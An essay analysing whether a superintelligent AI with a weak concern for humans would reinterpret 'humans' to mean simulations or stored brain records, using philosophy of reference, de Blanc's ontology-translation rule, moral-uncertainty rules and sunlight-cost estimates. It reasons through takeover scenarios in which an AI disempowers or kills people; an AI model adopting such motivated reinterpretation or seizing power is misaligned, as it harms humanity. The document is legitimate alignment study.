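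Non-intervention answers Soares's worry about an AI that leads people astray, though people could still go astray on their own. But the AI must first want to leave them alone. Soares thought an AI was much more likely to care about satisfying weak agents' preferences "in some sense" than about doing right by them as a reasonable person would. He thought an AI could more simply end up wanting to grant every wish within a budget.

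His series of endorsed steps also leads more naturally to some readings than to others. People might well accept one enhancement after another until they had become D, or move into simulations a few at a time. A series of welcome steps that ends with everyone in permanent storage is harder to imagine.

### Which reading does the protecting?

The argument from goal-content integrity assumes that the agent has a definite value to protect. An AI with an ambiguous concern for humans doesn't, because it still has to extend $H$ to cases in which bodies, memories and experience no longer go together. Adopting C looks disastrous if the AI judges by A, and adopting A looks like a waste of a planet if it judges by C. Each extension supports its own adoption, so the AI can't choose between them by trying to preserve its value.

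This objection is serious because, if the main projects influence the first choice of reading, goal-content integrity will protect that choice as firmly as it would have protected a better one. The theorem doesn't help here, because the model in Everitt's paper scores every possible history of actions and observations from the start, so no discovery can present a case that the utility function doesn't already cover. The paper does mention a related difficulty with agents whose utility function is meant to change as they learn what their designers want. A realistic agent of this kind would prefer to stop learning, because learning would change its present goals. Similarly, an AI that leaned towards C early on might lock in that reading before it had thought it through.

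One answer is that much of the value isn't in question. The discovery of carbon-14 raised doubts about some diamonds but not about ordinary ones. An AI can likewise be unsure whether a simulation counts as a person and still be sure that feeding a starving woman helps her and that poisoning her harms her. A participant in the 2023 exchange remarked that the wish not to die, or at least not to die out as a species, is so simple and deep-seated that almost any measure of what people want should detect it. An AI that holds these clear cases fixed has something definite to protect while it works out the borderline ones.

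Reading A has an advantage here because people who go on living on the Earth keep their bodies, memories, experiences and wants together, so the AI doesn't have to decide which of these it cared about. B, C and D each require it to judge that something people now have was unimportant. An AI that was honestly unsure what its concern meant could satisfy it by leaving people as they are, though this takes resources that the AI might want for its main projects.

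Clear cases don't settle everything, however. To reach C, the AI would have to destroy living bodies, which was plainly a harm in every case it learned from. But in nearly all of those cases, the person's memories were lost too. The AI could decide that killing was bad because it destroyed memories, and that killing someone after a perfect scan is therefore acceptable. It could then choose C while agreeing with every old judgement.

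An agent can also firmly oppose harming individuals without caring whether any exist. One person who commented on Soares's essay loathed factory farming and would have spent a large fraction of their resources to end it. They liked chickens but wouldn't have minded a future without them. An AI with this attitude to humans might never hurt a living person and still do nothing to stop humanity from ending with the present generation.

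Habryka would question even the clear cases. He thought it more likely than not that, after reflection, he would give beings alive now no special consideration over others who could exist. If he is right about himself, treating living people as a fixed point depends on a preference for the status quo, which reflection might remove. Christiano doubted that people would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures if they had enough time to think.

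### Protecting a value with a millionth of the weight

A realistic agent protects even the weakest value when doing so takes nothing from its other goals. In practice it may have to spend time and computing power examining its concepts, checking that its successors share its values and undoing mistakes. Let $\kappa$ be what this takes from the main projects, $p$ the probability that the value would otherwise change, and $\Delta H$ how much worse things would then go by its present meaning. Protection is worthwhile when

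$$w\,p\,\Delta H > (1-w)\,\kappa$$

Suppose $M$ and $H$ both run from 0 to 1, $w$ is a millionth, $p$ is one half and $\Delta H$ is 1. The agent should then be willing to give up to about half a millionth of its main projects' success to protect the value's meaning. Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so half a millionth would be about $50 million a year if success grew in proportion to resources. This could pay for a lot of thought about what "human" means. At a weight of a trillionth, the same calculation gives $50 a year, although an AI that controlled far more than humanity does now would have a larger budget.

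Precision could be a greater problem than money. Suppose the AI tests each successor by measuring its overall performance to within one part in 100,000. Losing a value with a weight of a millionth changes the total by at most one part in a million, so the test would miss it. The AI could test for the weak value separately, but only if it thought the value was worth a separate test. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because its agents compare expected values exactly.

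Other agents could also give an agent reason not to protect the value's meaning. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* lists rare cases in which a system would agree to change its goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its original goals to avoid destruction. An AI competing with others might trade away its concern for humans because, by its own standards, it would lose very little.

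Contributors to the later discussion of the exchange disagreed about how much competition would matter. One thought tiny amounts of caring were especially likely to wear away as AIs built further AIs and those best at seizing resources spread. Another replied that an AI with a slight concern for humans could do whatever it needed to stay competitive and act on the concern later, so competition needn't select against that concern. But the second contributor also thought that in an all-out race where energy production boiled the oceans, an AI might have to build huge shelters to keep people alive, and a millionth or a billionth of its concern might not be enough to justify building them. Such an AI could let people die without changing its mind about what its concern for them meant.

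## Whether the value had a definite referent all along

An agent can protect the meaning of its weak value only if the value already means something definite. Suppose the trustees of the river find a letter in which the landowner explained that she wanted water to keep reaching the farms downstream. Most of the water now runs down the new channel, so she would have wanted them to preserve the new channel. One trustee hopes to drain her own meadow and has concluded that "the river" always meant the old bed. She is mistaken, and her wish to drain the meadow explains why she believes this but is not evidence of what the landowner's will means.

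There may be no such letter, though, and the landowner may never have thought anything that would settle which channel she meant. If both readings fit everything she said and wanted, a trustee who picks the old bed for the sake of a meadow is as faithful to her as one who picks it because it is pretty. The first trustee's only mistake is to say that the will always meant the old bed, when the will left the choice open and she made it.

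An AI's slight concern for humans may or may not have had a definite referent all along. If it did, the AI is uncertain about a fact, namely what the concern referred to, and it makes an error if it lets the resources at stake decide what it believes. If it didn't, several readings are equally faithful, and the AI can choose the one that takes the fewest resources from its stronger goals without misinterpreting the concern. Even then, the AI would be wrong to believe that this reading was what it had cared about before.

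### Newton's "mass"

It may seem odd that a word could be useful and still not refer to anything definite. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that this happens in science, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example was "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Relativity replaced their one quantity with two. An object's rest mass, $m_0$, stays the same however fast the object moves. Its relativistic mass, $m_r$, is its momentum divided by its velocity, and it grows with speed:

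$$m_r = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $v$ is the object's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, the relativistic mass and the rest mass differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no way to tell them apart. At 87 percent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is twice the rest mass.

Newtonians believed that an object keeps the same mass when it speeds up, which is true of rest mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. No quantity satisfies both beliefs. According to Michael Devitt's summary in *Reference* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Field concluded that the Newtonians' word "mass" referred "partially" to both quantities and determinately to neither.

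Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, with an example from before Newton, when people did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight because the two go together on the surface of the Earth. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon has twice the mass of a 5-kilogram rock on the Earth, but about a third of the weight. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the old sense of the word. But a rock with both more mass and more weight than another is definitely heavier in that sense.

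A value without a definite referent can still rule out some outcomes. If an AI's concern for humans could refer to living people, running simulations, stored records or altered successors, with no fact about which, an AI that poisoned everyone and preserved nothing of them would still have failed by every reading.

How we interpret one word also limits how we can interpret related words. Field discusses an isolated community that invents its own symbols, / and \\, for the two square roots of −1. Nothing could determine which of them is our $i$, since the two roots behave identically mathematically. But anyone who translates / as $i$ must translate \\ as $-i$. Similarly, an AI that counted stored records as humans would have to count erasing a record as a death. It couldn't treat a record as a person when it wanted to clear a city and as mere data when it ran short of storage. This constraint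 doesn't prevent the AI from adopting reading C, but it makes moving from C to keeping nothing at all harder.

Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, deny that words are ever indeterminate in this way. They think there is always a fact, even about whether a moderately wealthy man is "rich", but that we sometimes can't find out what it is. Field calls this view "beyond belief". He thinks the question about the wealthy man is nothing like the facts we can never learn, such as some details of the inside of a black hole. If Williamson is right, an AI that chose a reading based on its main projects would always risk being mistaken. But it could never discover the mistake by investigating, so the hidden fact would do little to protect us.

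### Beliefs that don't add up to one

An AI might not know which position it is in. It could think that its concern for humans probably had a definite referent while allowing that it might not have. Field describes how a careful reasoner could handle this. Let $A$ be the claim that stored records count as humans. The reasoner divides its confidence into three parts: $q_+$ that $A$ is definitely true, $q_-$ that $A$ is definitely false, and $q_0$ that there is no fact either way. Its degree of belief in $A$ is then $q_+$, and its degree of belief in "not $A$" is $q_-$, so that

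$$Q(A) + Q(\text{not } A) = 1 - q_0$$

where $Q$ stands for degree of belief. Suppose the AI's numbers are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. It believes to degree 0.3 that records count and to degree 0.2 that they don't. The missing half doesn't represent evidence that the AI has yet to collect. It represents the AI's suspicion that the question has no answer, and Field thinks it is misguided to speculate about a question of that kind.

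Motivated reinterpretation would change these numbers. If the AI assigned the missing half of its credence to the convenient answer, its credence that records count would rise to 0.8, although it had learned nothing new. An AI could instead leave that half unassigned and decide, for the sake of its other goals, to act as if records counted. It might act the same way at first, but its beliefs would remain accurate.

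### How often meanings are really open

Most loosely defined words still have a definite referent. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, sorts the beliefs people hold about a thing into those that clearly help to define the word, those that clearly don't, and those that perhaps do. Atoms, for instance, are by definition the smallest parts of matter that chemistry can separate. Whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition is unclear, but the same objects qualify either way. A word refers definitely if only one thing fits the beliefs that clearly help to define it, and that thing also fits all the beliefs that perhaps do.

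By this standard "human" refers well enough today, because the same eight billion or so people qualify whether the definition mentions bodies, memories or experience. The word would stop referring well enough if something fitted the core but failed some of the doubtful parts, as a simulated mind might. Papineau accepts that this has happened to a few scientific words, including "mass" and "gene", but he regards them as exceptions.

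He also thinks we can find out which beliefs define a word by asking the people who use it what they would say if one of their beliefs about the thing turned out to be false. One could do the same with an AI before it had anything to gain from the answer. If it said firmly that a stored record which nobody runs is not a living person, C was never one of its open readings. Language models are trained on a lot of philosophy and science fiction about uploaded minds, so their concept of a human doesn't come only from cases where body, memory and experience go together. But these texts contradict each other, and a model's answers might too.

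Causal theories of reference offer another way for a value to have a definite referent. They hold that a word refers to whatever was present when people first applied it, even if their beliefs about that thing were wrong. An AI that formed its concern by dealing with actual people would then care about those people, whatever it later concluded about physics or minds. Papineau prefers the view that theories define words, partly because a causal theory might give a referent to "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once wrongly thought burning things released. A causal theory would also only partly determine what the AI's concern refers to. It would exclude altered successors who had never met the AI, but a person who was present had both a body and memories, and pointing at her doesn't settle which of these has to survive.

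When a word's meaning does turn out to be open, other motives can settle it. Scientists once thought that electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, were both fluids. Neither is, yet we still say that electricity exists and that caloric does not. Papineau doubts that anything in the meanings of the words or in the evidence made this the right result. He finds it plausible that scientists kept the old word when they wanted to appear as heirs to a tradition and dropped it when they wanted to break with that tradition.

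This is a human example of outside goals deciding what becomes of a concept, although Papineau offers it as a likely explanation, not a finding about particular scientists. He isn't troubled by it, because scientists can describe everything they know about heat with or without the word "caloric". But if an AI decides that "human" covers stored records, it makes a different plan, so the freedom to choose what a word means could do a great deal of harm when the word is part of a value.

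Physicists have since settled what "mass" means as well. Okun wrote in *The Concept of Mass* (1989) that modern relativity has only one mass, which doesn't vary with velocity, and he called it "the Newtonian mass". If Field is right, Newton hadn't meant rest mass, but the name makes it easy to suppose that he had. In that case, a later decision has come to look like a discovery, though nobody need have been dishonest.

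### De Blanc's translation rule

Field and Papineau explain when a meaning is open, but they don't give an agent a procedure for carrying a goal into a new model. De Blanc proposed such a procedure in 2011, and it is useful here because we can check exactly what influences its result.

His agent's model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent senses something that depends on that state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The old model $O_0$ has the matrices $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new model $O_1$ has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

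The agent's utility function $U$ scores only the states of the old model. To score a new state, the agent needs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain. For example, it might send a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new state then gets the average score of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by probability, which de Blanc writes as $U \circ \phi$.

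To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ even though it may not exactly reverse the first. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match.

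De Blanc measures the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution $q$ approximates another, $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to things that $p$ makes likely. If $p$ makes a result certain and $q$ gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then picks the pair of maps that minimizes

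$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula as printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensation terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. De Blanc's explanation in words gives the version above.)

In the corridor example, the agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its old model has four places, its new one has five, and its goal is to stand at the right end. De Blanc's program began with random maps and improved them step by step. It sometimes got stuck at maps that small changes couldn't improve but that were not the best available, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result:

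| Place in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching place in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value after translation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end. The program found this without any instruction about corridor ends, because matching the right end to anything else would have made the predictions worse.

The goal survives cleanly partly because the agent can sense the right end directly. De Blanc's numbers also imply that an agent that wanted to stand in the third of the four places would now want to stand in the fourth of the five, and would value the middle place about half as much. That seems a reasonable compromise, but the old goal didn't assign partial value to any place.

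The sum has no term for effort or for the agent's other goals. The maps depend only on how the two models move and what they lead the agent to sense, and de Blanc required that only the structure of the models should matter. The translation would be the same even if reaching the right end took enormous effort or the agent had a better use for the space there. By the earlier test for drift and pull, the main projects of an AI that used this rule would exert no pull.

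The rule would probably count against stored records too. In the old model, humans answer when someone speaks to them and move out of the way of falling objects. Stored records do neither, so an AI that matched them to "living humans" would make poor predictions. Living people on Earth fit the old model best, and simulated people might fit fairly well if the AI could talk to them. But this is a guess about a case far beyond anything de Blanc tested. He called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

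De Blanc also suggested that programmers could specify a family of possible models and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then never face an open choice that its other goals could influence. This would solve the problem completely if the programmers could foresee every model the agent might adopt, but that seems unlikely for an AI that learns much faster than they do.

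### Adding a term for cost

It would take only a small change to make the rule favour convenient readings. De Blanc's paper contains nothing like the following, and the numbers are invented for illustration. Let $d_r$ be the misfit of reading $r$, meaning the lowest total that any pair of maps can reach if it puts the goal there. Let $c_r$ be what the reading takes from the agent's main projects, and let $\lambda$ be how much weight the agent gives to that when it interprets its goal. The agent picks the reading with the lowest

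$$d_r + \lambda c_r$$

Suppose the right end has a misfit of 0.2 and a cost of 1, while the place one step short has a misfit of 0.9 and a cost of 0. If $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, the totals are $0.2 + \lambda$ and $0.9$. The agent chooses the right end when $\lambda$ is below 0.7 and the nearer place when $\lambda$ is above 0.7.

The threshold for $\lambda$ depends on the difference between the two places' misfits. If both had a misfit of 0.2, any $\lambda$ above zero would make the agent choose the one that better suited its stronger goals. So the agent's stronger goals must influence interpretation substantially to change the result when a value has a definite referent, but the slightest influence is enough when several readings fit equally well. Designers could nearly eliminate this bias, and the agent would still choose the reading that best suited its stronger goals whenever the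 meaning was open.

An agent could also reach a biased result with $\lambda$ at zero, where the formula itself is neutral. De Blanc's program found several different maps, and he kept the best. An agent that stopped searching when it found a map it liked, but kept searching when it found one it disliked, would favour convenient readings.

### What the old scores leave open

Thomas Colthurst, in a 2013 response to de Blanc's paper, argued that a translation can fit the old goal perfectly and still not be what the agent wants. He imagined an agent that thinks the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along the line as possible. It then learns that each position is really ten, making a hundred in all. If every new position inherits the score of its old position, the scores rise in steps. The agent sees no difference between positions 10 and 19 but thinks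 20 is much better than 19. Colthurst thought the agent would really want the scores to rise smoothly.

(One reader pointed out that de Blanc's maps can be uncertain, which would smooth the steps, as the half-and-half middle place in the corridor does. This makes the staircase less of a problem for de Blanc, but it doesn't remove the choice that Colthurst had noticed.)

Colthurst proposed that the new scores of all the positions that belong to one old position should average to the old score. Many functions satisfy this, so the agent should choose among them by some further preference. He suggested preferring functions that are smooth, symmetrical and simple. He called such preferences "meta-preferences" and said it was the designer's job to supply good ones.

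The same choice arises with the four readings of "humans". Suppose the AI's old model had a single state, "humanity survives", with a score of 1. In the new model, all four readings correspond to that state. If the AI counts them equally when it takes the average, each of these ways of scoring them fits:

| | A: living people | B: simulations | C: stored records | D: altered successors | Average |
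|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only living people count | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only stored records count | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The old score doesn't determine which row the AI should use, so something else has to. The AI's main projects could influence the choice, since a preference for scores that leave more resources for everything else would be one more meta-preference, and the averages don't exclude it. Colthurst didn't suggest such a preference, but he gave an example that shows how little the old goal may settle. A robot that was designed to be cautious about gambling with one resource discovers another. Nothing in its old goal determines whether it should be cautious about the new one.

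Smoothness and simplicity are not safe choices here either. The simplest row gives all four readings the same score, so an AI that used it would have no reason to prefer living people to records. It would take whichever outcome best suited its main projects, which could easily be C. Its stronger goals would only have broken a tie that a neutral rule had created, without influencing what its concern meant, but from outside this would look exactly like motivated reinterpretation.

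Another of Colthurst's points favours the opposite view. He thought that an agent usually doesn't need to invent a map between its models, because the evidence for the new model supplies one. For example, physicists who learned from special relativity that nothing can go faster than light also learned from it how to add velocities. An AI that learned how brains work would similarly learn how its old observations of people relate to neurons and memories, so it would have less room to choose a map that suited it. However, "mass" shows the limits of this. We know from relativity precisely how both rest mass and relativistic mass relate to Newton's quantity, and that is why we know that both fit.

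### What an uncertain agent should do

If the AI thinks its concern probably had a definite referent, it should try to find out what the referent was. It could study the examples it learned from, look at its earlier judgements about unusual cases, or ask the people who trained it what they had in mind. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on moral information. While it investigates, the AI should avoid steps it can't undo. It can scan living people later if it decides that records are what matter, but if it destroys their bodies first, it can't go back to reading A.

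The AI may have to act before it knows what its value refers to. MacAskill and colleagues recommend that people who are unsure which moral theory is true maximize expected choice-worthiness, and a similar approach would work for the AI. Under this approach, a person scores each option by each theory, weights each score by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true), and picks the option with the highest total. How much an option takes from the AI's main projects can affect what the AI does in the end, but it shouldn't affect the AI's credences about what the value refers to.

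Newberry and Ord (2021) compare this with simpler rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using the example of Kira choosing her dinner. She gives 40 percent credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30 percent to one on which pigs matter but clams don't, 10 percent to one on which all animals matter, and 20 percent to one that forbids pork. If she follows the theory she thinks likeliest, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams. If she also considers how much is at stake under each theory, she plausibly orders the lentil curry, because the pleasure she would lose matters little compared with how wrong killing animals would be under the other views.

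An AI that acts on its most likely theory could act on one it thinks is probably false, because the view it favors may be divided among many versions. Newberry and Ord describe someone who is 90 percent sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, split evenly among ten versions, and gives the remaining 10 percent to egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 percent, so egoism is the most likely single theory. An AI could similarly be 90 percent sure that its concern for people requires them to go on living, split evenly among ten views about where and how, and only 10 percent sure that stored records are enough. If it acted on its most likely reading, it would store the records. An AI with a motive to reach that result could do so by dividing the readings it found inconvenient into more and more versions.

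Expected choice-worthiness avoids this problem but has others. It requires comparing how much is at stake under different theories, and philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. An AI would face the same question if it tried to compare the badness of losing living people under reading A with the badness of losing records under reading C. The method can also give too much influence to an unlikely theory with enormous stakes. If an AI gave slight credence to the idea that every copy of a record counts as another human, it might conclude that it should fill the Earth with copies.

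The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested a different approach, the *parliamentary model*, as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly right. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and does what they would agree on after bargaining and voting. Newberry and Ord developed the model and tentatively favour a voting system in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A majority then can't simply ignore a minority, and the delegates have a reason to look for compromises.

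The readings of "humans" leave plenty of room for compromise. Delegates for living people could let the AI make harmless scans of everybody, which would satisfy the delegates for stored records with little loss to anyone. But the AI has to keep its main projects out of this parliament, because they are things it cares about, not views about what its concern for humans refers to. The AI weighs them later, when it decides how many resources to devote to humans at all. If the projects had delegates in proportion to their weight, those delegates would hold nearly all the seats and could choose any reading that suited the projects.

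The parliament also depends on every reading having some chance of being correct. In Field's terms, half of the AI's confidence belongs to no answer, and there is no obvious way to assign seats to that half. The AI could leave those seats empty and let the remaining delegates decide. This would keep its main projects from influencing the decision, but the meaning of its concern wouldn't require it.

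Soares would doubt that an AI would spend resources on more than one reading, just as he doubted that people would copy a young alien civilization to treat each copy differently. However, the people in that example know what the aliens want. An agent that is unsure what its own value refers to has a further reason to spend resources on two readings, because one of them may turn out to be worthless. This reason is strongest when a small amount of resources achieves most of what is valuable under each reading. If the value keeps rising in proportion to the resources spent on a reading, an agent that maximizes the expected total will usually put everything into one reading, as Soares expects.

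## What each reading costs and which decision rules choose the cheapest

An AI's main projects can influence what its weak value means only if a change of meaning would benefit them. The possible gains are tiny shares of a very large total, and nobody can estimate them precisely. But the resources that different readings of "humans" would take from those projects vary by factors of many thousands. Rough figures are therefore enough to show which readings an AI could accept with little loss to its projects, and how much depends on its decision rule.

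### The price in sunlight

Only reading A, in which living people stay on a sunlit Earth, has a price that is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI would otherwise capture all of the Sun's light. The Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of its own radius, while the Sun's whole output spreads over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. With both distances in metres, the Earth's share is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6.4\times 10^{6}}{2\times 1.5\times 10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

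where $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ is its distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky, who uses this figure in his essay on sunlight, compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. His point is that Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to hand over the money unless he wants to. An AI with a weak concern for humans does want to, a little, so what matters is whether it wants to enough.

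The figures for B and C are assumptions, chosen to show how the decision rules work. B, in which people's minds run as simulations, is assumed to use $10^{-15}$ of the Sun's output. That is about 380 gigawatts, or a little under 50 watts for each of eight billion people. In a comparison from Yudkowsky's essay, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive together uses about 800 gigawatts, or roughly $2\times 10^{-15}$ of the Sun's output. A simulated person is therefore assumed to use about half the power of a living one. Better computers might need much less, and a richly detailed simulated world might need more.

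Very little of the energy that A requires goes to keeping people alive. The Earth receives about 200,000 times as much energy from the sun as human bodies use, and most of it warms the land and the oceans. An AI that cared only about living bodies could keep them alive in shelters with much less energy, even if growing their food under lamps took many times more energy than their bodies use.

For C, in which records of people's brains stay in storage, the assumed fraction of resources used is $10^{-20}$, or about 4 megawatts. One large wind turbine can produce that much. Records that needed no power, only an occasional repair, could require even less.

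The resources reading D requires depend on how many altered successors the AI chooses to create and what it makes them like. A single successor running on 50 watts would use about $10^{-25}$ of the Sun's output, less than the amount assumed for storing everyone's records. A civilization of successors that filled the solar system would use far more than reading A requires. If the successors did useful work for the main projects, they could contribute more than they used.

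| Reading | Share of the Sun's output | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A: living people on a sunlit Earth | $4.5\times 10^{-10}$ | the Earth's share of sunlight |
| B: simulations | $10^{-15}$ | assumed |
| C: stored records | $10^{-20}$ | assumed |
| D: altered successors | no fixed price | depends on the alterations |

Greenblatt's estimates in his notes for Redwood Research follow a similar order. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, keeping people in shelters would take less than that, and keeping them only as simulations might take around a trillionth. But these are fractions of everything the AI could ever reach, not of one star, and he is mostly counting something other than energy.

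### Delay and interference

Greenblatt mostly has lost time in mind. An AI that wanted to grow as fast as possible might boil the oceans with waste heat, and to keep people alive it would have to hold back until they were safe. He guesses that this would delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the discussion of his notes, he added that leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would probably also delay it by less than a year.

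How much a month is worth depends on what the AI plans to do. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach today, but space is expanding, and about three move permanently out of reach each year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so a month's delay loses about $1.7\times 10^{-11}$ of it. An AI that gave its concern for humans a weight of a trillionth would accept a delay of less than two days for their sake. At a billionth it would accept five years, and at a millionth, five thousand years.

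Ord sees little reason to hurry, noting that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. These figures might therefore overstate the loss for an AI that could use the time to improve its designs. Ord's numbers also depend on the assumption that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

An impatient AI would lose far more from delay. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would reduce the value of its main projects by about 0.08 percent, and even a weight of a millionth would be hundreds of times too small to justify that loss. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions impatience as one reason a small motive could fail to save people, but adds that an impatient AI is less likely to seize power at all, because much of what it wanted would have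 lost its value by the time it won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

Counting delay changes how the readings compare. B and C both require the AI to scan everyone's brain before it makes the Earth uninhabitable, and Greenblatt thought this would take roughly as long as moving people into shelters. (An AI could kill people first and scan them afterwards, as in AI 2027, but that would save as much time for B as for C.) If delay matters most to the AI, storing people has almost no advantage over simulating them, and simulating them may not have much advantage over keeping them alive.

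Counting only the share of sunlight also leaves out the trouble that people might cause. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that taking people apart sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence. At such low weights, even a very small risk matters. If people left free on the Earth had a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the AI's main projects, the AI would lose more than twice as much in expectation from that chance alone as from giving up the sunlight. Reading C avoids this risk because nobody would be left to interfere, and in B people would live inside a computer that the AI controlled.

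But guarding people would take little energy. Ten guards for every person, each using as much power as a human body, would need about $2\times 10^{-14}$ of the Sun's output, roughly 20,000 times less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could keep humanity safe and harmless with a fraction of what it had set aside for humanity. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That would satisfy an AI with a weight of a millionth. If the weight were a trillionth, the chance would have to be below one in a trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that.

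### Four rules for choosing

Let $w$ be the weight of the weak value relative to the main projects, $p$ the AI's credence that a given reading is what the value refers to, and $c$ the price of that reading as a share of the resources available to the main projects. Suppose that the main projects do better in exact proportion to the resources they get, and that paying for the right reading satisfies the weak value completely. The AI then gains $w$ if it pays for the right reading, and it loses $c$ whether the reading is right or not. It could choose between readings in several ways:

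1. *Settle first.* The AI decides from the evidence which reading its value refers to, and then pays for it if $w > c$.
2. *Judge afterwards.* The AI scores each reading by the values it would have after adopting that reading.
3. *Hedge.* The AI pays for every reading for which $w \times p > c$.
4. *Break the tie.* The AI treats every reading that fits its old value as equally good and takes the one with the lowest price.

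For now, the prices are those in the table, with nothing added for delay or interference.

An AI that settles first decides what its value means without considering what it would have to give up to satisfy it. If it concludes that its concern for humans refers to A, it will spare the Earth at a weight of a millionth or a billionth, since both are greater than the $4.5\times 10^{-10}$ it would give up. At a trillionth it won't, and it will know that it has left the concern unsatisfied. This could be worse for people than self-deception, because an AI that had persuaded itself that its concern meant B would at least have run the simulations. But an AI that cares about A may also see some good in B. If it thought a simulated life was worth a hundredth as much as a life on Earth, the simulations would be worth $10^{-14}$ to it, ten times what it would give up to run them, and it would run them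 as a second best.

An AI that judges readings afterwards always chooses the cheapest one. Once it has adopted a reading, it regards its concern for humans as fully satisfied, whichever reading it was. Every reading therefore scores $w - c$, and since $w$ is the same for all of them, the choice depends only on the cost $c$, not on the evidence for a reading or the strength of the concern. Everitt and colleagues describe hedonistic agents that choose their goals this way, and realistic agents that would instead score every reading by the values they already had.

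An AI that followed this rule consistently would go further than stored records. It could decide that caring about humans only ever meant wanting them to have existed, which is already true and takes no resources. So the rule tends to leave a weak value requiring nothing of the AI, and an AI that ended up with C would need some other reason for stopping there.

### What hedging pays for

Hedging suits an AI that thinks its value has a definite referent but isn't sure what it is. It pays for a reading when its credence in that reading is greater than $c/w$:

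| Weight of the concern | Credence needed for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 0.00045 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-14}$ |
| A billionth | 0.45 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-11}$ |
| A trillionth | never | 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ |

If the AI's concern has a weight of a millionth, the AI spares the Earth even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 2,000 chance that this is what the concern was about. At a weight of a trillionth, it doesn't spare the Earth however sure it is, because it would need a credence of 450 and credence can't exceed 1.

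Christiano put the threshold at nearly the same level in the 2023 exchange. Soares had said it might be misleading not to mention that an AI might store people's brains and perhaps run them later. Christiano replied that the difference between this and ordinary death is important if the AI's kindness is around a trillionth, but that at a billionth he didn't think people would have to die at all. He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone, and he thought climate damage from rapid industrial growth mattered much more than sunlight.

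In this calculation, a billionth is enough only if the AI is fairly sure what its concern means. An AI that gave each of the four readings a credence of 0.25 would value A at a quarter of a billionth. That is less than the value of the sunlight it would give up, so it would take the sunlight. It would do this even though its main projects hadn't influenced its beliefs and it hadn't misinterpreted anything. Ambiguity alone can therefore make people lose the Earth when the weight of the concern is close to the value of that sunlight.

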